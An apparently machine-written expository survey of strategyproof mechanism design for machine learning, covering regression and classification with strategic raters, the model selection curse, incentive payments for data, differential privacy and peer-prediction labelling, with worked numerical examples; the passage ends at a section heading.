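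*Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* (2018) proves a related result about two people choosing a point in two or more dimensions, where each wants the chosen point to be close to their own preferred point. If a deterministic rule is group strategyproof and picks the point both people prefer whenever they agree, one of them is a dictator. In one dimension, a rule can meet these conditions without a dictator, for example by always picking the leftmost of the two preferred points.

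If the conjecture is right, no such rule has a finite ratio. Suppose one rater gives a score of 0 at *x* = 0 and *x* = 0.01, and another gives a score of 1 at *x* = 1 and *x* = 1.01. The line *y* = *x* fits all four points with an average error of 0.005. But the first rater's favourite line is *y* = 0 and the second's is *y* = 1, and each has an average error of 0.5 across the four points. The ratio is 100, and it grows without limit as each rater's two points move closer together.

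The difficulty comes from having several labels per person. When each person has one point, Chen and colleagues found many strategyproof rules for any number of features, so the number of coefficients alone does not cause the difficulty.

### Choosing between two classifiers

Meir and colleagues ask the same question about yes/no labels. The designer chooses a *classifier*, which labels every input positive or negative, and a respondent's loss is the share of their inputs it mislabels. If each person has only one input, choosing the classifier with the fewest errors is strategyproof. When the chosen classifier mislabels someone's input, the only other label they could report is the one the classifier gives, and reporting that would make the designer more likely to choose the same classifier.

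When each person labels several inputs, people can gain by lying even if the designer has only two classifiers to choose from. One of the paper's examples is a university committee that decides whether teaching assistants should continue a strike. Each department's representative reports how many assistants support it, and the committee adds up the numbers. If 60% of economics assistants oppose the strike, their representative serves most of them better by claiming that all of them oppose it.

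Project-and-fit also solves this problem. The designer treats each department as unanimous, weights it by size, and chooses the majority answer. The rule is group strategyproof, and its worst-case ratio is again 3, the best possible for a deterministic strategyproof rule.

A lottery can reduce the ratio to 2. The designer adds up the sizes of the departments on each side and chooses between the two classifiers with probabilities proportional to the squares of these totals. In the example with 101 raters, the totals are in the ratio 51 to 50, so the lottery returns 0 about 51% of the time. The error falls from 7,600 to an expected 5,150, which is 1.98 times the minimum.

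Squaring the weights matters when one side is much larger. Suppose there are ten raters with 101 labels each. Nine give only negative labels, and the tenth gives 51 positive and 50 negative. The negative classifier makes 51 errors and the positive one makes 959. If the probabilities were proportional to the weights themselves, the lottery would select the positive classifier 10% of the time, and the expected number of errors would be 2.8 times the minimum. With squared weights, it selects the positive classifier about 1.2% of the time, and the expected number of errors is 1.2 times the minimum.

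If the labels are only a sample, the number needed depends on how people behave when honesty is not their best choice. Meir and colleagues first assume only that people are honest whenever lying cannot help them. For 100 raters, their bound then requires about 46,000 labels each to keep the expected error rate within 10 percentage points of twice the minimum. If people instead always choose the answer that is best for them, one input is enough. Each rater labels it as their preferred classifier would, whatever its true label, which amounts to voting for that classifier.

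### Training a shared spam filter

When the designer has more than two classifiers to choose from, having everyone care about the same inputs helps a lot. Meir and colleagues call this condition *shared inputs* and illustrate it with a company that wants to filter its internal email. Managers label the last 1,000 messages sent to all employees as work-related or spam. The head of research thinks that about 90% of the messages from Sales are unimportant and may label all of them as spam. The head of Sales may expect this and label them all as work-related.

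A deterministic rule still does badly here. If the company always uses the filter that best fits one fixed manager's labels, it can make up to 2n − 1 times the minimum number of errors, or 19 times with ten managers. For some classes of filters, every deterministic strategyproof rule has a worst-case ratio of errors to the minimum that grows in proportion to *n*. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which does apply when the class is rich enough for the managers' labels to express the rankings the theorem requires.

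Picking the manager at random is much better. With *n* equally important managers, the expected number of errors is at most 3 − 2/n times the minimum, whatever class of filters the company uses. Let B be the best filter for the whole group and P the chosen manager's favourite.

1. The chosen manager disagrees with P on no more messages than with B, because P is her favourite.
2. P and B therefore disagree with each other on at most twice as many messages as she and B do.
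3. For any other manager, P makes at most as many errors as B, plus one for each message on which P and B disagree.
4. Averaged over everyone who might be picked, this gives at most three times the errors of B. The chosen manager's own errors do not increase at all, which reduces the ratio by 2/n.

Suppose there are ten managers and B makes an average of 50 errors per manager on the 1,000 messages. A randomly chosen manager's favourite filter then makes at most 140. If each manager's labels match some available filter exactly, the ratio falls to 2 − 2/n, or at most 90 errors. Meir and colleagues consider ratios of 2 or 3 quite good when the smallest possible error rate is low, but not very useful when it is above 5–10%.

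| Setting | Best deterministic ratio | Best known ratio with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 3 | 2 |
| Any class, shared inputs | Grows in proportion to *n* | 3 − 2/n |
| Any class, shared inputs, each person's labels match some classifier | Grows in proportion to *n* | 2 − 2/n |

The first two lottery results give the best possible guarantees. For the second, *Tight bounds for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Almagor and colleagues, 2011) proves that strategyproof rules must pick a dictator at random with fixed probabilities. In 2012, it was still not known whether the third could be improved.

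A rough idea of the right filter does not help much either, although similar advice improves the guarantees for fitting a constant. Balkanski and Zhu show that if a lottery has a ratio below 3 when the advice is correct, its ratio can grow in proportion to the number of people, *n*, when the advice is wrong. If a deterministic rule avoids a ratio proportional to *n* when the advice is good, it has no finite guarantee when the advice is bad.

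Random dictatorship also does not deter every coalition. Suppose the filter must let through exactly 100 messages and the chosen manager considers 150 messages work-related. Many filters are equally good for her, so she can adjust her labels to get the one a colleague prefers. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that for filters with a fixed quota, no rule that prevents such favours has a finite ratio, even if it uses a lottery over deterministic rules. Any such rule sometimes rejects a filter that everyone considers perfect. The problem disappears if each manager's labels always match an available filter exactly, because the dictator then has only one favourite.

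Without shared inputs, step 3 of the argument fails. P and B may agree on nearly all the messages that matter to the chosen manager and disagree on most of those that matter to somebody else. Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2010) show that strategyproof rules then have no constant ratio even for some standard classes, such as *linear separators*, which divide the inputs with a straight line or plane. Search raters are closer to this case than to the managers who share a mailing list. Giving every rater the same pairs to label would not make the inputs shared in the required sense, because an animal lover who labels queries about car insurance still cares mainly about the results for wildlife.

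## A user describing herself to a system that selects variables

Search raters supply the labels that train a model, and they disagree about what it should do. A patient who fills in a clinic's questionnaire supplies only the input to a model that the clinic has already fitted to other people's data. The clinic uses her answers to predict the best dose for her. She can still gain by lying, even though she and the clinic both want that prediction to be accurate.

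Eliaz and Spiegler (2019), in *The Model Selection Curse*, show this with a single yes/no trait, such as smoking. The ideal outcome is β₀ for a user without the trait and β₀ + β₁ for a user with it. The designer doesn't know these numbers and has one noisy observation of each: y₀ = β₀ + ε₀ and y₁ = β₀ + β₁ + ε₁. The errors ε₀ and ε₁ are independent draws from the same distribution, with mean zero. The designer chooses b₀ and b₁ to minimise

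(y₀ − b₀)² + (y₁ − b₀ − b₁)² + C,

where C is a fixed charge that applies only if b₁ is not zero. If the designer keeps the trait, the model fits both observations exactly, so a user gets y₁ if she reports the trait and y₀ if she doesn't. If the designer drops it, everybody gets the midpoint, and the squared errors add up to half the squared gap between y₀ and y₁. With C = 50, the designer therefore keeps the trait only if the gap is at least 10. The charge is there to prevent overfitting, since a model with two coefficients and two observations otherwise reproduces all the noise.

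An estimator is *incentive-compatible* if honesty minimises the user's expected squared error whatever the true values of β₀ and β₁. The expectation is over the samples the designer might have drawn, because the user cannot see which sample was drawn. A weaker version requires honesty to minimise the expected error only under a particular belief about β₀ and β₁.

### An answer that rarely matters

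Suppose the clinic adjusts a standard dose, and the ideal adjustment is 0 mg for non-smokers and 1 mg for smokers. Each observation is 9 too high with probability 0.1 and 1 too low with probability 0.9. There are four possible samples:

| y₀ | y₁ | Probability | Smoker's adjustment if honest | Smoker's adjustment if she lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.09 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
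| 9 | 10 | 0.01 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| −1 | 10 | 0.09 | 10 | −1 |

Her answer matters only in the last row, where the gap is 11. Her ideal is 1, so her loss there is 9² = 81 if she is honest and 2² = 4 if she lies. Over all four samples, her expected loss is 10.94 if she is honest and 4.01 if she lies. A non-smoker should tell the truth, because his loss in the last row is 1 if he is honest and 100 if he lies. So everyone should claim to be a non-smoker, and the clinic learns nothing from asking.

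The clinic would also prefer the smoker to lie, since it wants her dose to be right. It could do almost as well by never using the trait, which would give her an expected loss of 4.75. If it always used the trait, her expected loss would be 9 if she were honest and 10 if she lied.

If a designer shared the user's beliefs and chose the best dose given her answer and the sample, the user would have no reason to want a different dose. Eliaz and Spiegler argue that for almost all beliefs, no familiar machine-learning procedure behaves exactly like such a designer. They therefore take the procedure as fixed and ask how a user should respond to it.

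### The model selection curse

Eliaz and Spiegler named the effect after the *winner's curse* in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the winner is often the one that overestimated it most. A careful bidder therefore asks what the field is probably worth if its bid wins, and bids less. Similarly, the smoker should ask how accurate the model is when her answer affects the dose. The true gap is 1, so an estimated gap large enough for the clinic to keep the trait must be mostly noise.

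An exaggerated gap is not enough to make lying pay, because the error could be at either end. When the clinic keeps the trait, the smoker's gain from lying is

(y₁ − y₀)(ε₀ + ε₁ − β₁).

In the example, this is 11 × (−1 + 9 − 1) = 77, the difference between 81 and 4. The gap is too large mainly because the estimate for smokers is far too high. The estimate for non-smokers is only slightly too low, so the smoker's ideal dose is closer to that estimate.

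The result does not depend on a precise threshold. In this example, the user benefits from lying at any threshold above 1 and up to 11. For thresholds up to 9, the clinic also keeps the trait when the estimates are 9 for non-smokers and 0 for smokers. Honesty is better by 63 in that sample, but the sample in which lying is better by 77 is equally likely. More generally, Eliaz and Spiegler prove that for any positive charge, some noise distribution makes the estimator not incentive-compatible.

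### When honesty is safe

With one trait and no noise, honesty is always best. If the designer drops the trait, the answer has no effect, and if the designer keeps it, the honest answer gives the user her exact ideal. A lasso penalty, which is proportional to the size of b₁, pulls the two fitted values towards each other, but each remains closer to the correct group's ideal.

Honesty is also safe without a penalty if the designer has equally many observations of each group. The two estimates are then equally noisy, so lying only adds a bias of β₁. With unequal samples, a user may prefer the wrong group's estimate because it is more precise. If the clinic had one observation of a smoker and 100 of non-smokers, with the same noise as before, a smoker's expected loss would be 9 if she were honest and 1.09 if she lied. This may be a more common reason to lie than the model selection curse, since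 designers often have little data on people with rare traits.

The third safe case is symmetric noise, where errors of a given size are equally likely in either direction. A large gap is then as likely to come from an estimate that is too low for non-smokers as from one that is too high for smokers. For any given gap, ε₀ + ε₁ averages zero, so only the −β₁ term in the formula remains, and a smoker who lies is worse off on average. For example, suppose each error is +3 or −3 with equal probability, which gives the same variance as before. With a threshold of 6, the clinic keeps the trait only when the estimates are −3 for non-smokers and 4 for smokers. This gap is seven times the true one, but the smoker's loss is still smaller if she is honest (9) than if she lies (16).

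### Why larger samples may not help

More observations make the estimates more accurate on average, but the user still cares only about the samples in which her answer matters. The 2018 version of *The Model Selection Curse* analyzes this kind of two-valued noise as the sample grows and the threshold stays fixed. Applied to the clinic's numbers, its analysis implies that the smoker still does better by lying for any true effect between 0 and about 4.1. In the rare samples where the clinic keeps the trait, the estimates are close to −1 and 9, so her loss is about 64 if she is honest and about 4 if she lies.

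However, these samples quickly become rarer as the groups grow. With one observation per group, the clinic keeps the trait 9% of the time. With ten per group, the probability is about 3 in a billion, so the expected gain from lying is practically zero. The estimator still fails the formal definition, which requires that lying never help, but few people would bother to lie for so small a gain.

Designers also usually reduce the penalty as their samples grow. Eliaz and Spiegler left open how quickly the penalty would have to fall to keep people honest.

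### Several traits

A penalty on the fitted curve does no harm when respondents supply their own labels and the designer minimises absolute error, but it can cause problems when users supply the inputs, even if the noise is symmetric or absent. *On incentive-compatible estimators* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2022) studies several yes/no traits, with normally distributed noise and the same number of observations for every combination of traits.

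Suppose there is no noise and three traits change the ideal dose by +11, −9 and −9. With a threshold of 10, the designer keeps only the first. The model then assigns everyone half of each dropped effect, which lowers every dose by 9. A patient with none of the traits should get 0 but gets −9. If she claims the first trait, she gets 2, which reduces her loss from 81 to 4. Each dropped effect is below the threshold, but together they create a large error that she can partly cancel by lying about the remaining trait.

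With noisy data and only two traits, a user can benefit from lying for some true effects. This holds even under ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients and shrinks them without dropping any. Eliaz and Spiegler write that ridge regression is safe, which is true for one trait, but their own condition for a beneficial lie implies that it is false for two. Suppose the true effects are 1 and −20 and ridge regression shrinks both by 10%, to 0.9 and −18. A patient with neither trait should get 0, but the model gives her −0.95 if she is honest and −0.05 if she claims the first trait.

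Whether a user wants to lie also depends on what she believes about the effects of the traits. Eliaz and Spiegler show that honesty is best if she thinks at most one trait matters. It is also best if her beliefs about the effects are independent and she considers a positive effect of any size as likely as a negative effect of the same size.

The situation is different if she expects all the traits to push in the same direction. Suppose a website uses *cookies*, small files stored on her computer, to record which of ten other sites she has visited. Each visit raises her ideal value by 1, but the penalty halves the estimated effects on average. If she has visited two of the sites, her ideal is 2 and the model's average prediction is 3.5. Deleting both cookies lowers it to 2.5, which is closer to her ideal. If she has visited five, the average prediction is 5, which is right. If she has visited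 eight, it is 6.5 when it should be 8, and deleting cookies would make it worse. So only people with few cookies have a reason to delete them.

### The lasso with many traits

Observing every combination of traits soon becomes impossible as the number of traits grows, since 20 yes/no traits have more than a million combinations. Caner and Eliaz (2021), in *Non-Manipulable Machine Learning*, study the lasso in a more realistic setting, where the designer has a random sample and may have more traits than observations. They find that the penalty can also be too small. The model then includes many irrelevant traits, and a user who knows this can report zeros for those traits to remove their influence on her prediction.

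Caner and Eliaz prove that the lasso is incentive-compatible in large samples if few traits matter, the data and the lies are not too extreme, and the penalty λ stays above a minimum:

λ ≥ P^(1/16)/√s.

Here *s* is the number of traits that matter, and P is the probability of a sample in which the lasso's usual error bounds may fail. The sixteenth root keeps this minimum high even when P is tiny. If P is one in a million, its sixteenth root is 0.42. But for the estimates to approach the true effects, *s* × λ must shrink towards zero as the sample grows. Caner and Eliaz argue that a designer can meet both requirements in some cases, such as when the number of traits grows exponentially with the sample. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller penalty might also keep people honest.

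They also ran simulations with 20 relevant traits. With 500 traits and 400 people in the sample, honest users had an average squared error of about 24. The error rose to 334 when users overstated or understated every trait by 5, and to 24.7 when they did so by 0.2. These are not the most tempting lies, because users would gain more by choosing which traits to misreport.

The penalty in the simulations also made the predictions poor. Predicting zero for everybody would have given an average squared error of about 33, not much worse than the lasso's 24. With 100 traits and 400 people, the lasso's error for honest users was still about 26, whereas ordinary least squares would have had an error below 1, by a rough calculation. More data would not help, because this penalty never falls below 1, however large the sample. A later version, *Should Humans Lie to Machines?* by Caner and Eliaz, extends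 the theory to a class of nonlinear models.

### What a user would have to know

The smoker can exploit the model selection curse deliberately only if she knows roughly how large the true effect is, when the clinic drops a trait, and how the noise is distributed. Mistakes can lead to large losses. If the noise were skewed the other way, with errors of −9 and +1, the clinic would keep the trait only when the estimates were −9 and 2. Her loss would then be 1 if she answered honestly and 100 if she lied. A patient who knows only that the model exaggerates the effect of smoking cannot tell which answer is better.

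Eliaz and Spiegler interpret a failure of incentive compatibility to mean that the user would benefit from answering untruthfully. They do not claim that users reason this way, but they note that firms could sell advice on how to answer, as they do for search rankings. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* assumes that users know how likely the learner is to prefer each possible model, but concedes that real users may have differing beliefs about this.

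Users who can experiment may not need a theory to decide what to tell the system. A user can delete a cookie, see whether the recommendations improve, and restore it if they don't. This works even when the estimator is incentive-compatible, because that guarantee holds on average over all possible samples, while she is testing the one model the website fitted. A patient choosing a drug dose can experiment much less.

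The designer may not notice the lies. Caner and Eliaz point out that if half the users have a trait and everybody gives the wrong answer, the answers still split evenly. If the designer later fits a new model to those answers, the errors will affect other people too.

In *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) suggest using altered answers when users and designers both want accurate predictions. In one example, users of a recommendation system adjust their profiles until its predictions match their opinions of items they have already tried. The designer trains the model to be accurate on these adjusted profiles and tells users how it works, so that their changes help as much as possible. The system can then use what users know about themselves, but the designer has to predict how they will respond. Levanon and Rosenfeld assume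 that the designer knows the users' private information during training, and their experiment on fashion data used simulated responses.

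## Buying data points that cost effort or privacy

The patient who fills in a clinic's questionnaire wants an accurate dose. Other respondents care only about their payment minus the value they place on the effort or privacy they give up by answering.

Suppose a city hires three people to measure the traffic noise in a square. If it pays a flat fee, each of them does best by staying home and making up a number. If it pays more for measurements that people say are accurate, everyone will say theirs are. Chen, Ghavidel and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Estimation in the Presence of Strategic Data Sources*, use these two failures to show why the problem is hard. The city cannot check the reports against the true noise level, because that is what it is trying to learn.

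### Paying for effort

Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, compare each report with a prediction based on everyone else's. The designer gives worker *i* a point xᵢ and asks for the value of an unknown function there. If the worker puts in effort *e*, measured in money, the report yᵢ is right on average and has variance σᵢ(e)². The designer pays

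cᵢ − dᵢ(yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ)²,

where ŷ₋ᵢ is the value at xᵢ of a model fitted to the other workers' data, and cᵢ and dᵢ are constants that the designer announces in advance.

If the workers' errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared gap is the variance of the worker's own report plus the variance of the prediction, Vᵢ. The worker therefore expects to gain

cᵢ − dᵢσᵢ(e)² − dᵢVᵢ − e.

Only the second and fourth terms depend on the worker's effort. The designer chooses dᵢ so that, at the intended effort, one more dollar of work would reduce the expected penalty by one dollar, and then chooses cᵢ so that the expected payment equals the cost of the work.

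In the city's case, let each reading cost $1 of effort and have a variance of 36, so the average of *e* readings has a variance of 36/e. The city wants six readings from each person. It sets d = 1 and c = 15. If the other two people take six readings each, the average of their reports has a variance of 3, and the third person faces these choices:

| Readings | Variance of her report | Expected payment | Payment minus effort |
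|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | −$24 | −$25 |
| 3 | 12 | $0 | −$3 |
| 6 | 6 | $6 | $0 |
| 12 | 3 | $9 | −$3 |

The city gets six readings from her and pays her $6 on average. Cai and colleagues prove that a designer can always do as well as if they could order each worker to make the ideal effort and had to reimburse only that effort.

The same payment discourages false reports. If she adds 3 decibels to her average, the expected squared gap rises by 9, so her expected payment falls by $9. But this argument requires the others to be honest. If the other two both add 3 decibels, she earns the most by adding 3 too, and if all three report 60 without measuring anything, each receives $15 for no work. Cai and colleagues prove that a worker does best by putting in the intended effort whatever the others do, but in their model workers choose only how hard to work, not what to report.

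Even when the others are honest, the payment rewards her best guess, which may differ from her measurement. Suppose she already believed that the level was about 60, with a variance of 6, and her six readings average 70. Her best guess is now 65, so she should report 65. If all three people do this, the city counts their shared prior belief three times. Chen, Ghavidel and colleagues ask each person for both the measurement and the best guess, then combine the answers with a formula that counts the shared belief only once.

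### What the designer must know

The designer does not need to know the true function or the exact distribution of the errors, but does need to know several other things:

- how each worker's effort affects accuracy;
- that the errors are independent and average zero;
- where the designer will want to make predictions, in order to choose the points and effort levels;
- that the fitting method still works when one person's data is missing, and that its expected error does not depend on the true function. Ordinary linear and polynomial regression qualify. Ridge regression needs an extra term in the payment, because its bias depends on the truth.

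The first of these is the hardest to find out. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, object that a known relationship between effort and quality may not exist in practice. If one of the city's measurers has a better device than the city thinks, with a variance of 16 per reading, she takes four readings and makes a profit of $4. If her device is worse, with a variance of 64, even her best choice, eight readings, would lose her $4, so she turns down the job.

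The payments are also risky. With normally distributed errors, a person who takes all six readings still owes the city money about one time in five. The theory assumes people care only about the average payment. A city that could not collect fines would have to pay more or weaken the penalty.

### Several buyers for the same data

A measurer can sell the same measurement to several buyers. Suppose two companies want the same noise data and both use the payment above, the first with d = 1 and the second with d = 3. The measurer responds to the total d of 4 by taking 12 readings. Both companies get a report with a variance of 3, whatever each of them pays. Together they must pay her at least $12, but she does not care how they divide it.

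When several buyers use the same data source, each wants the others to pay most of the cost, as Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues point out in *Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings* (2017). They also show that the source has no reason to add noise to the data it sells to a less generous buyer, because every buyer's payment rises with accuracy. In *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* (2019), they prove that for a broad class of effort functions, the buyers' game has either no equilibrium or infinitely many, and they give conditions under which every equilibrium is inefficient. With a single buyer, by contrast, Cai and colleagues' payments lead to one efficient outcome.

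### Data markets and shared data

Recent work drops the assumption that the buyer knows how good each source is. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) starts with a second-price auction for information. The buyer multiplies each seller's price per record by the variance of that seller's records, and buys from the seller with the lowest product.

Suppose one seller asks $1 for records with a variance of 36, and another asks $4, its true cost, for records with a variance of 4. The scores are 36 and 16, so the second seller wins. The buyer pays it 36/4 = $9 per record, the price at which the two sellers would be equally good value. If the buyer's formula calls for 100 records, the seller receives $900 and spends $400.

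If the buyer knows the variances, sellers do best to state their true costs. If the buyer doesn't know them, the winning seller can exaggerate the quality of its data. When it claims a variance of 2, the price doubles to $18 per record and the formula calls for only 50 records, so the seller still receives $900 but spends only $200.

Hu and colleagues therefore let the buyer estimate the variance from the delivered records and cancel the contract if it is clearly worse than the seller claimed. They prove that a seller then does approximately best by being almost honest, claiming slightly less quality than it has and adding a little to its price. Both distortions vanish as the number of records grows.

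A variance check would not catch a seller who invents records with an acceptable variance, and paying per record would reward sellers for padding their data. Clinton and colleagues address invented data by comparing whole datasets. Suppose several hospitals submit blood-pressure readings. To score one hospital, the designer draws a random reading from the others' data, say 130, and calculates the share of the others' remaining readings that are no higher than 130. The designer then uses the hospital's own submission to make the best possible forecast of that share, and charges the hospital the forecast's squared error.

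If the other hospitals are honest, altering the data can only make this forecast worse on average, because the designer already makes the best use of genuine data. More genuine data improves the forecast, so the penalty also encourages hospitals to submit more of it. The exact result requires the designer to have a prior over the possible distributions of readings. A simpler version needs no prior, but honesty is then only approximately best, with an error that shrinks as the datasets grow. In experiments with text and images, contributors who padded their data with output from generative models received higher penalties than honest ones.

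A designer with some trusted data can compare each contributor's data with it instead of with other contributors' data. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) reviews both approaches and argues that comparing contributors with each other may not reward them fairly for the value of their data.

In groups that swap data without money, how much each member collects also depends on what it expects from the others. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) studies three sets of rules for such groups and proves that honesty is an equilibrium under two of them. Under the third, a member can understate how much data it is willing to collect so that the others collect more. It can then collect more than it said it would and benefit from their extra work.

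### Rules that barely respond to one person

Answering can also reduce a person's privacy. Someone who answers a survey about alcohol may worry that the published result will reveal something about her own drinking. *Differential privacy*, which computer scientists introduced in 2006, measures this risk. A randomised rule is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data multiplies or divides the probability of any set of results by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, this factor is about 1.105, so a result with a 10% chance before the change has between a 9.0% and an 11.1% chance after it.

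The usual way to make a published statistic differentially private is to add noise. One person can change the mean of 1,000 reports on a scale from 0 to 10 by at most 0.01, so adding Laplace noise with an average size of 0.1 makes the published mean differentially private with ε = 0.1.

McSherry and Talwar showed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that differential privacy also limits what people can gain by lying. Pai and Roth give a short proof in *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013). Each possible result gets a score from 0 to 1 for how much a respondent likes it, and U is her expected score if she is honest. Lying raises the probability of each result by a factor of at most e^ε, so her expected score if she lies is at most e^ε × U. Because U is at most 1, her gain is at most e^ε − 1, which is at most 2ε when ε is at most 1. The same argument works for a coalition of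 *k* people, with kε in place of ε.

The proof holds whatever people want, and the designer needs no payments. It therefore applies to the search raters who each label many examples, for whom an exactly strategyproof rule may have to be a dictatorship.

McSherry and Talwar's *exponential mechanism* shows how much protecting privacy reduces accuracy. The designer picks a model at random, giving each one a probability proportional to exp(−ε × total error/2), where total error is the sum of the raters' error rates, each between 0 and 1. With 100 possible models, 1,000 raters and ε = 0.1, there is a 95% probability that the average error rate is within about 15 percentage points of the best possible, which is a poor guarantee. With 100,000 raters, it is within about 0.15 points.

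Having a large number of people is not enough without such a rule. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012) give an example in *Mechanism Design in Large Games* that Pai and Roth adapt to false reports. Suppose 501 people prefer the mountains and 500 prefer the beach, and a rule sends everybody to whichever place fewer people say they prefer. If one mountain lover claims to prefer the beach, the beach gains the majority and everybody goes to the mountains. One report out of 1,001 decides the result, and a private rule would have to smooth out this jump.

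### Little reason to lie, little reason to be honest

In *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) object to McSherry and Talwar's approach because a person's report hardly changes the result, whether or not it is honest. Under a differentially private rule, every report is therefore approximately the best one, and in some cases a lie is strictly better than the truth. Somebody who can barely affect the result also has little reason to spend ten minutes on a questionnaire.

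Nissim and colleagues' own solution is to occasionally run a second rule that punishes lies. In their example, a government funds two of three retraining programmes, and each person then joins the funded programme they like better. Someone may falsely rank their second choice last to help their first choice win. So with a small probability, the government funds two programmes at random and assigns people according to the rankings they reported. If the liar's first choice is not one of the two, they end up in the programme they like least.

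The government can use this threat rarely because the private rule makes the gain from lying so small. If people value the three programmes at 1, 2/3 and 1/3, a person who lies loses 1/9 on average whenever the government uses the second rule. With ε = 0.001, lying gains at most 0.002 under the private rule, so the government only needs to use the second rule 1.8% of the time.

This solution requires people to be bound by what they reported. Survey respondents usually are not, so the designer has to pay them for honesty. But a differentially private payment would barely depend on the person's answer, so it could not reward honesty. Researchers who design such payments therefore use *joint differential privacy*. Kearns and colleagues had introduced it for rules that recommend an action to each person, because useful advice must depend on what that person wants. Applied to payments, it means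 that everything other people can see, including the fitted model and the payments they receive, may depend only slightly on one person's report, but her own payment may depend on it strongly.

Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2014), in *Buying Private Data without Verification*, use this idea for a yes/no question, such as whether a professor has AIDS. Asking people how much money they want for their answer can reveal it, because a high price may suggest that the answer is yes. Earlier research had shown that when prices can reveal answers in this way, no voluntary scheme with finite payments can produce a useful estimate if it asks people for their price. Ghosh and colleagues ask only for the answer and pay people according to how well it predicts a noisy average of everyone's answers. They use a noisy average because a payment based on one other person's answer would reveal that answer.

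### Private and honest regression

*Truthful Linear Regression* (Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett, 2015) extends this to fitting a line. Suppose a health agency wants to relate alcohol consumption to age. It can verify people's ages but not how much they drink.

Without privacy concerns, the agency could fit ordinary least squares and pay people with a quadratic scoring rule. It would use a woman's age and answer to work out what average she should expect for her age, then score that expectation against a line fitted to the other answers. Suppose someone who drinks 20 units a week should expect an average of 12, and someone who drinks 10 should expect an average of 10. If the woman drinks 20 and says so, the agency scores her as if she had predicted 12, which is what she actually expects. If she says 10, it scores her as if she had predicted 10, and her expected payment falls by (12 − 10)²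 = 4 times a constant *b*. This also solves the problem of the noise measurer who reported 65 instead of 70, because the agency converts her answer into a best guess for her. To make that conversion, the agency must share her prior beliefs about the line.

To protect privacy, Cummings and colleagues change the method as follows:

1. The agency randomly divides the respondents into two groups.
2. It fits one line to everyone and one to each group, using ridge regression with a penalty of γ times the sum of the squared coefficients.
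3. It adds random noise to the coefficients of all three lines and publishes the first.
4. It pays each person by comparing the prediction that their answer implies with the noisy line for the other group.

The agency cannot use ordinary least squares because one person's data can move the line by any amount, so no fixed amount of noise would hide their effect. The ridge penalty limits this effect, but it also pulls the coefficients towards zero. An honest answer then no longer matches the other group's line on average, and people gain by shifting their answers towards the biased line. If the penalty weight γ grows more slowly than the number of respondents *n*, this bias disappears as *n* grows.

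Cummings and colleagues assume that a person's privacy cost is at most cᵢε², where cᵢ measures how much they value privacy, and that very high values of cᵢ are rare. The designer then chooses a number δ, which must be below 1/2 and sometimes lower. With high probability, the guarantees have these orders of magnitude:

| Quantity | Order as *n* grows |
|---|---|
| Privacy parameter ε | n^(−1+δ) |
| Possible gain from a false answer | n^(−3/2+δ) |
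| Share of people who may lie or stay away | n^(−δ) |
| Squared error of the coefficients | n^(−δ) |
| Total payments | n^(−1/2+δ) |

Surprisingly, the total cost falls to zero as the survey grows. Each person's privacy cost depends on the square of ε, so it falls faster than the number of people rises.

These results apply to very large samples, and the paper's settings can work badly even with a million people. Suppose there is one feature, the coefficient is known to lie between −1 and 1, individual errors are at most 1, and δ = 0.2. The formulas then shrink the coefficient by about 43% and add noise with an average size of 1.5, so guessing zero would be more accurate. The fixed part of the payments totals about five cents across all respondents.

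Cummings and colleagues note that a designer willing to spend more can do much better. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 20,000, the shrinkage is about 6% and the average noise is 0.03. With money in dollars, the assumed privacy cost for someone with a cᵢ of 50 is at most half a cent. Paying everyone half a cent would cost about $5,000.

The payments also only partly answer the objection about honesty. With the paper's settings, changing an answer changes the expected payment by an amount of order n^(−3/2), which may be less than some people's privacy cost. If that cost is the same whatever they answer, an almost honest answer is still best. But if a false answer protects their privacy better, they may value that protection more than the payment they lose. The guarantee is then weak, because every answer, honest or not, is within order n^(−3/2+δ) of the best one. The designer can fix this by increasing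 *b* to order n^(−3/2+2δ). A substantial lie then loses a person more in expected payment than it can save them in privacy cost, and the total payments still shrink as n grows, as long as δ is below 1/4.

Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that the total would not fall to zero if dealing with each person had a fixed cost. If answering takes ten minutes and people want $2 for their time, a million answers cost $2 million, no matter how little the respondents care about privacy.

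## Paying for labels when there is no answer key

The city that bought noise readings could charge people for the distance between their report and everyone else's. The obvious equivalent for labels is to pay two workers whenever they give the same one. Suppose a company wants to train a filter for abusive comments. It sends the same comments to two crowd workers, Maya and Leo, who label each one "abusive" or "fine", and nobody can check the labels. If both read carefully and answer honestly, 100 comments produce these answers on average:

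| | Leo: abusive | Leo: fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Maya: abusive** | 8 | 12 |
| **Maya: fine** | 12 | 68 |

They agree on 76 comments. But if Maya labels everything "fine", she agrees with Leo on 80 and doesn't have to read anything. Even when she has read a comment and found it abusive, she is more likely to match Leo by saying "fine", because he finds only 8 of the 20 comments she finds abusive to be abusive. Leo faces the same incentives. If both always say "fine", they agree on all 100 comments and the company learns nothing about which ones are abusive.

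Faltings describes an online game that collected image labels by giving players points for matching each other. Its designers gave no points for words on a list of overly general labels. This helps only if none of the listed words is the right label, so a company with only two possible labels can't ban either one.

### Comparing the same item with different items

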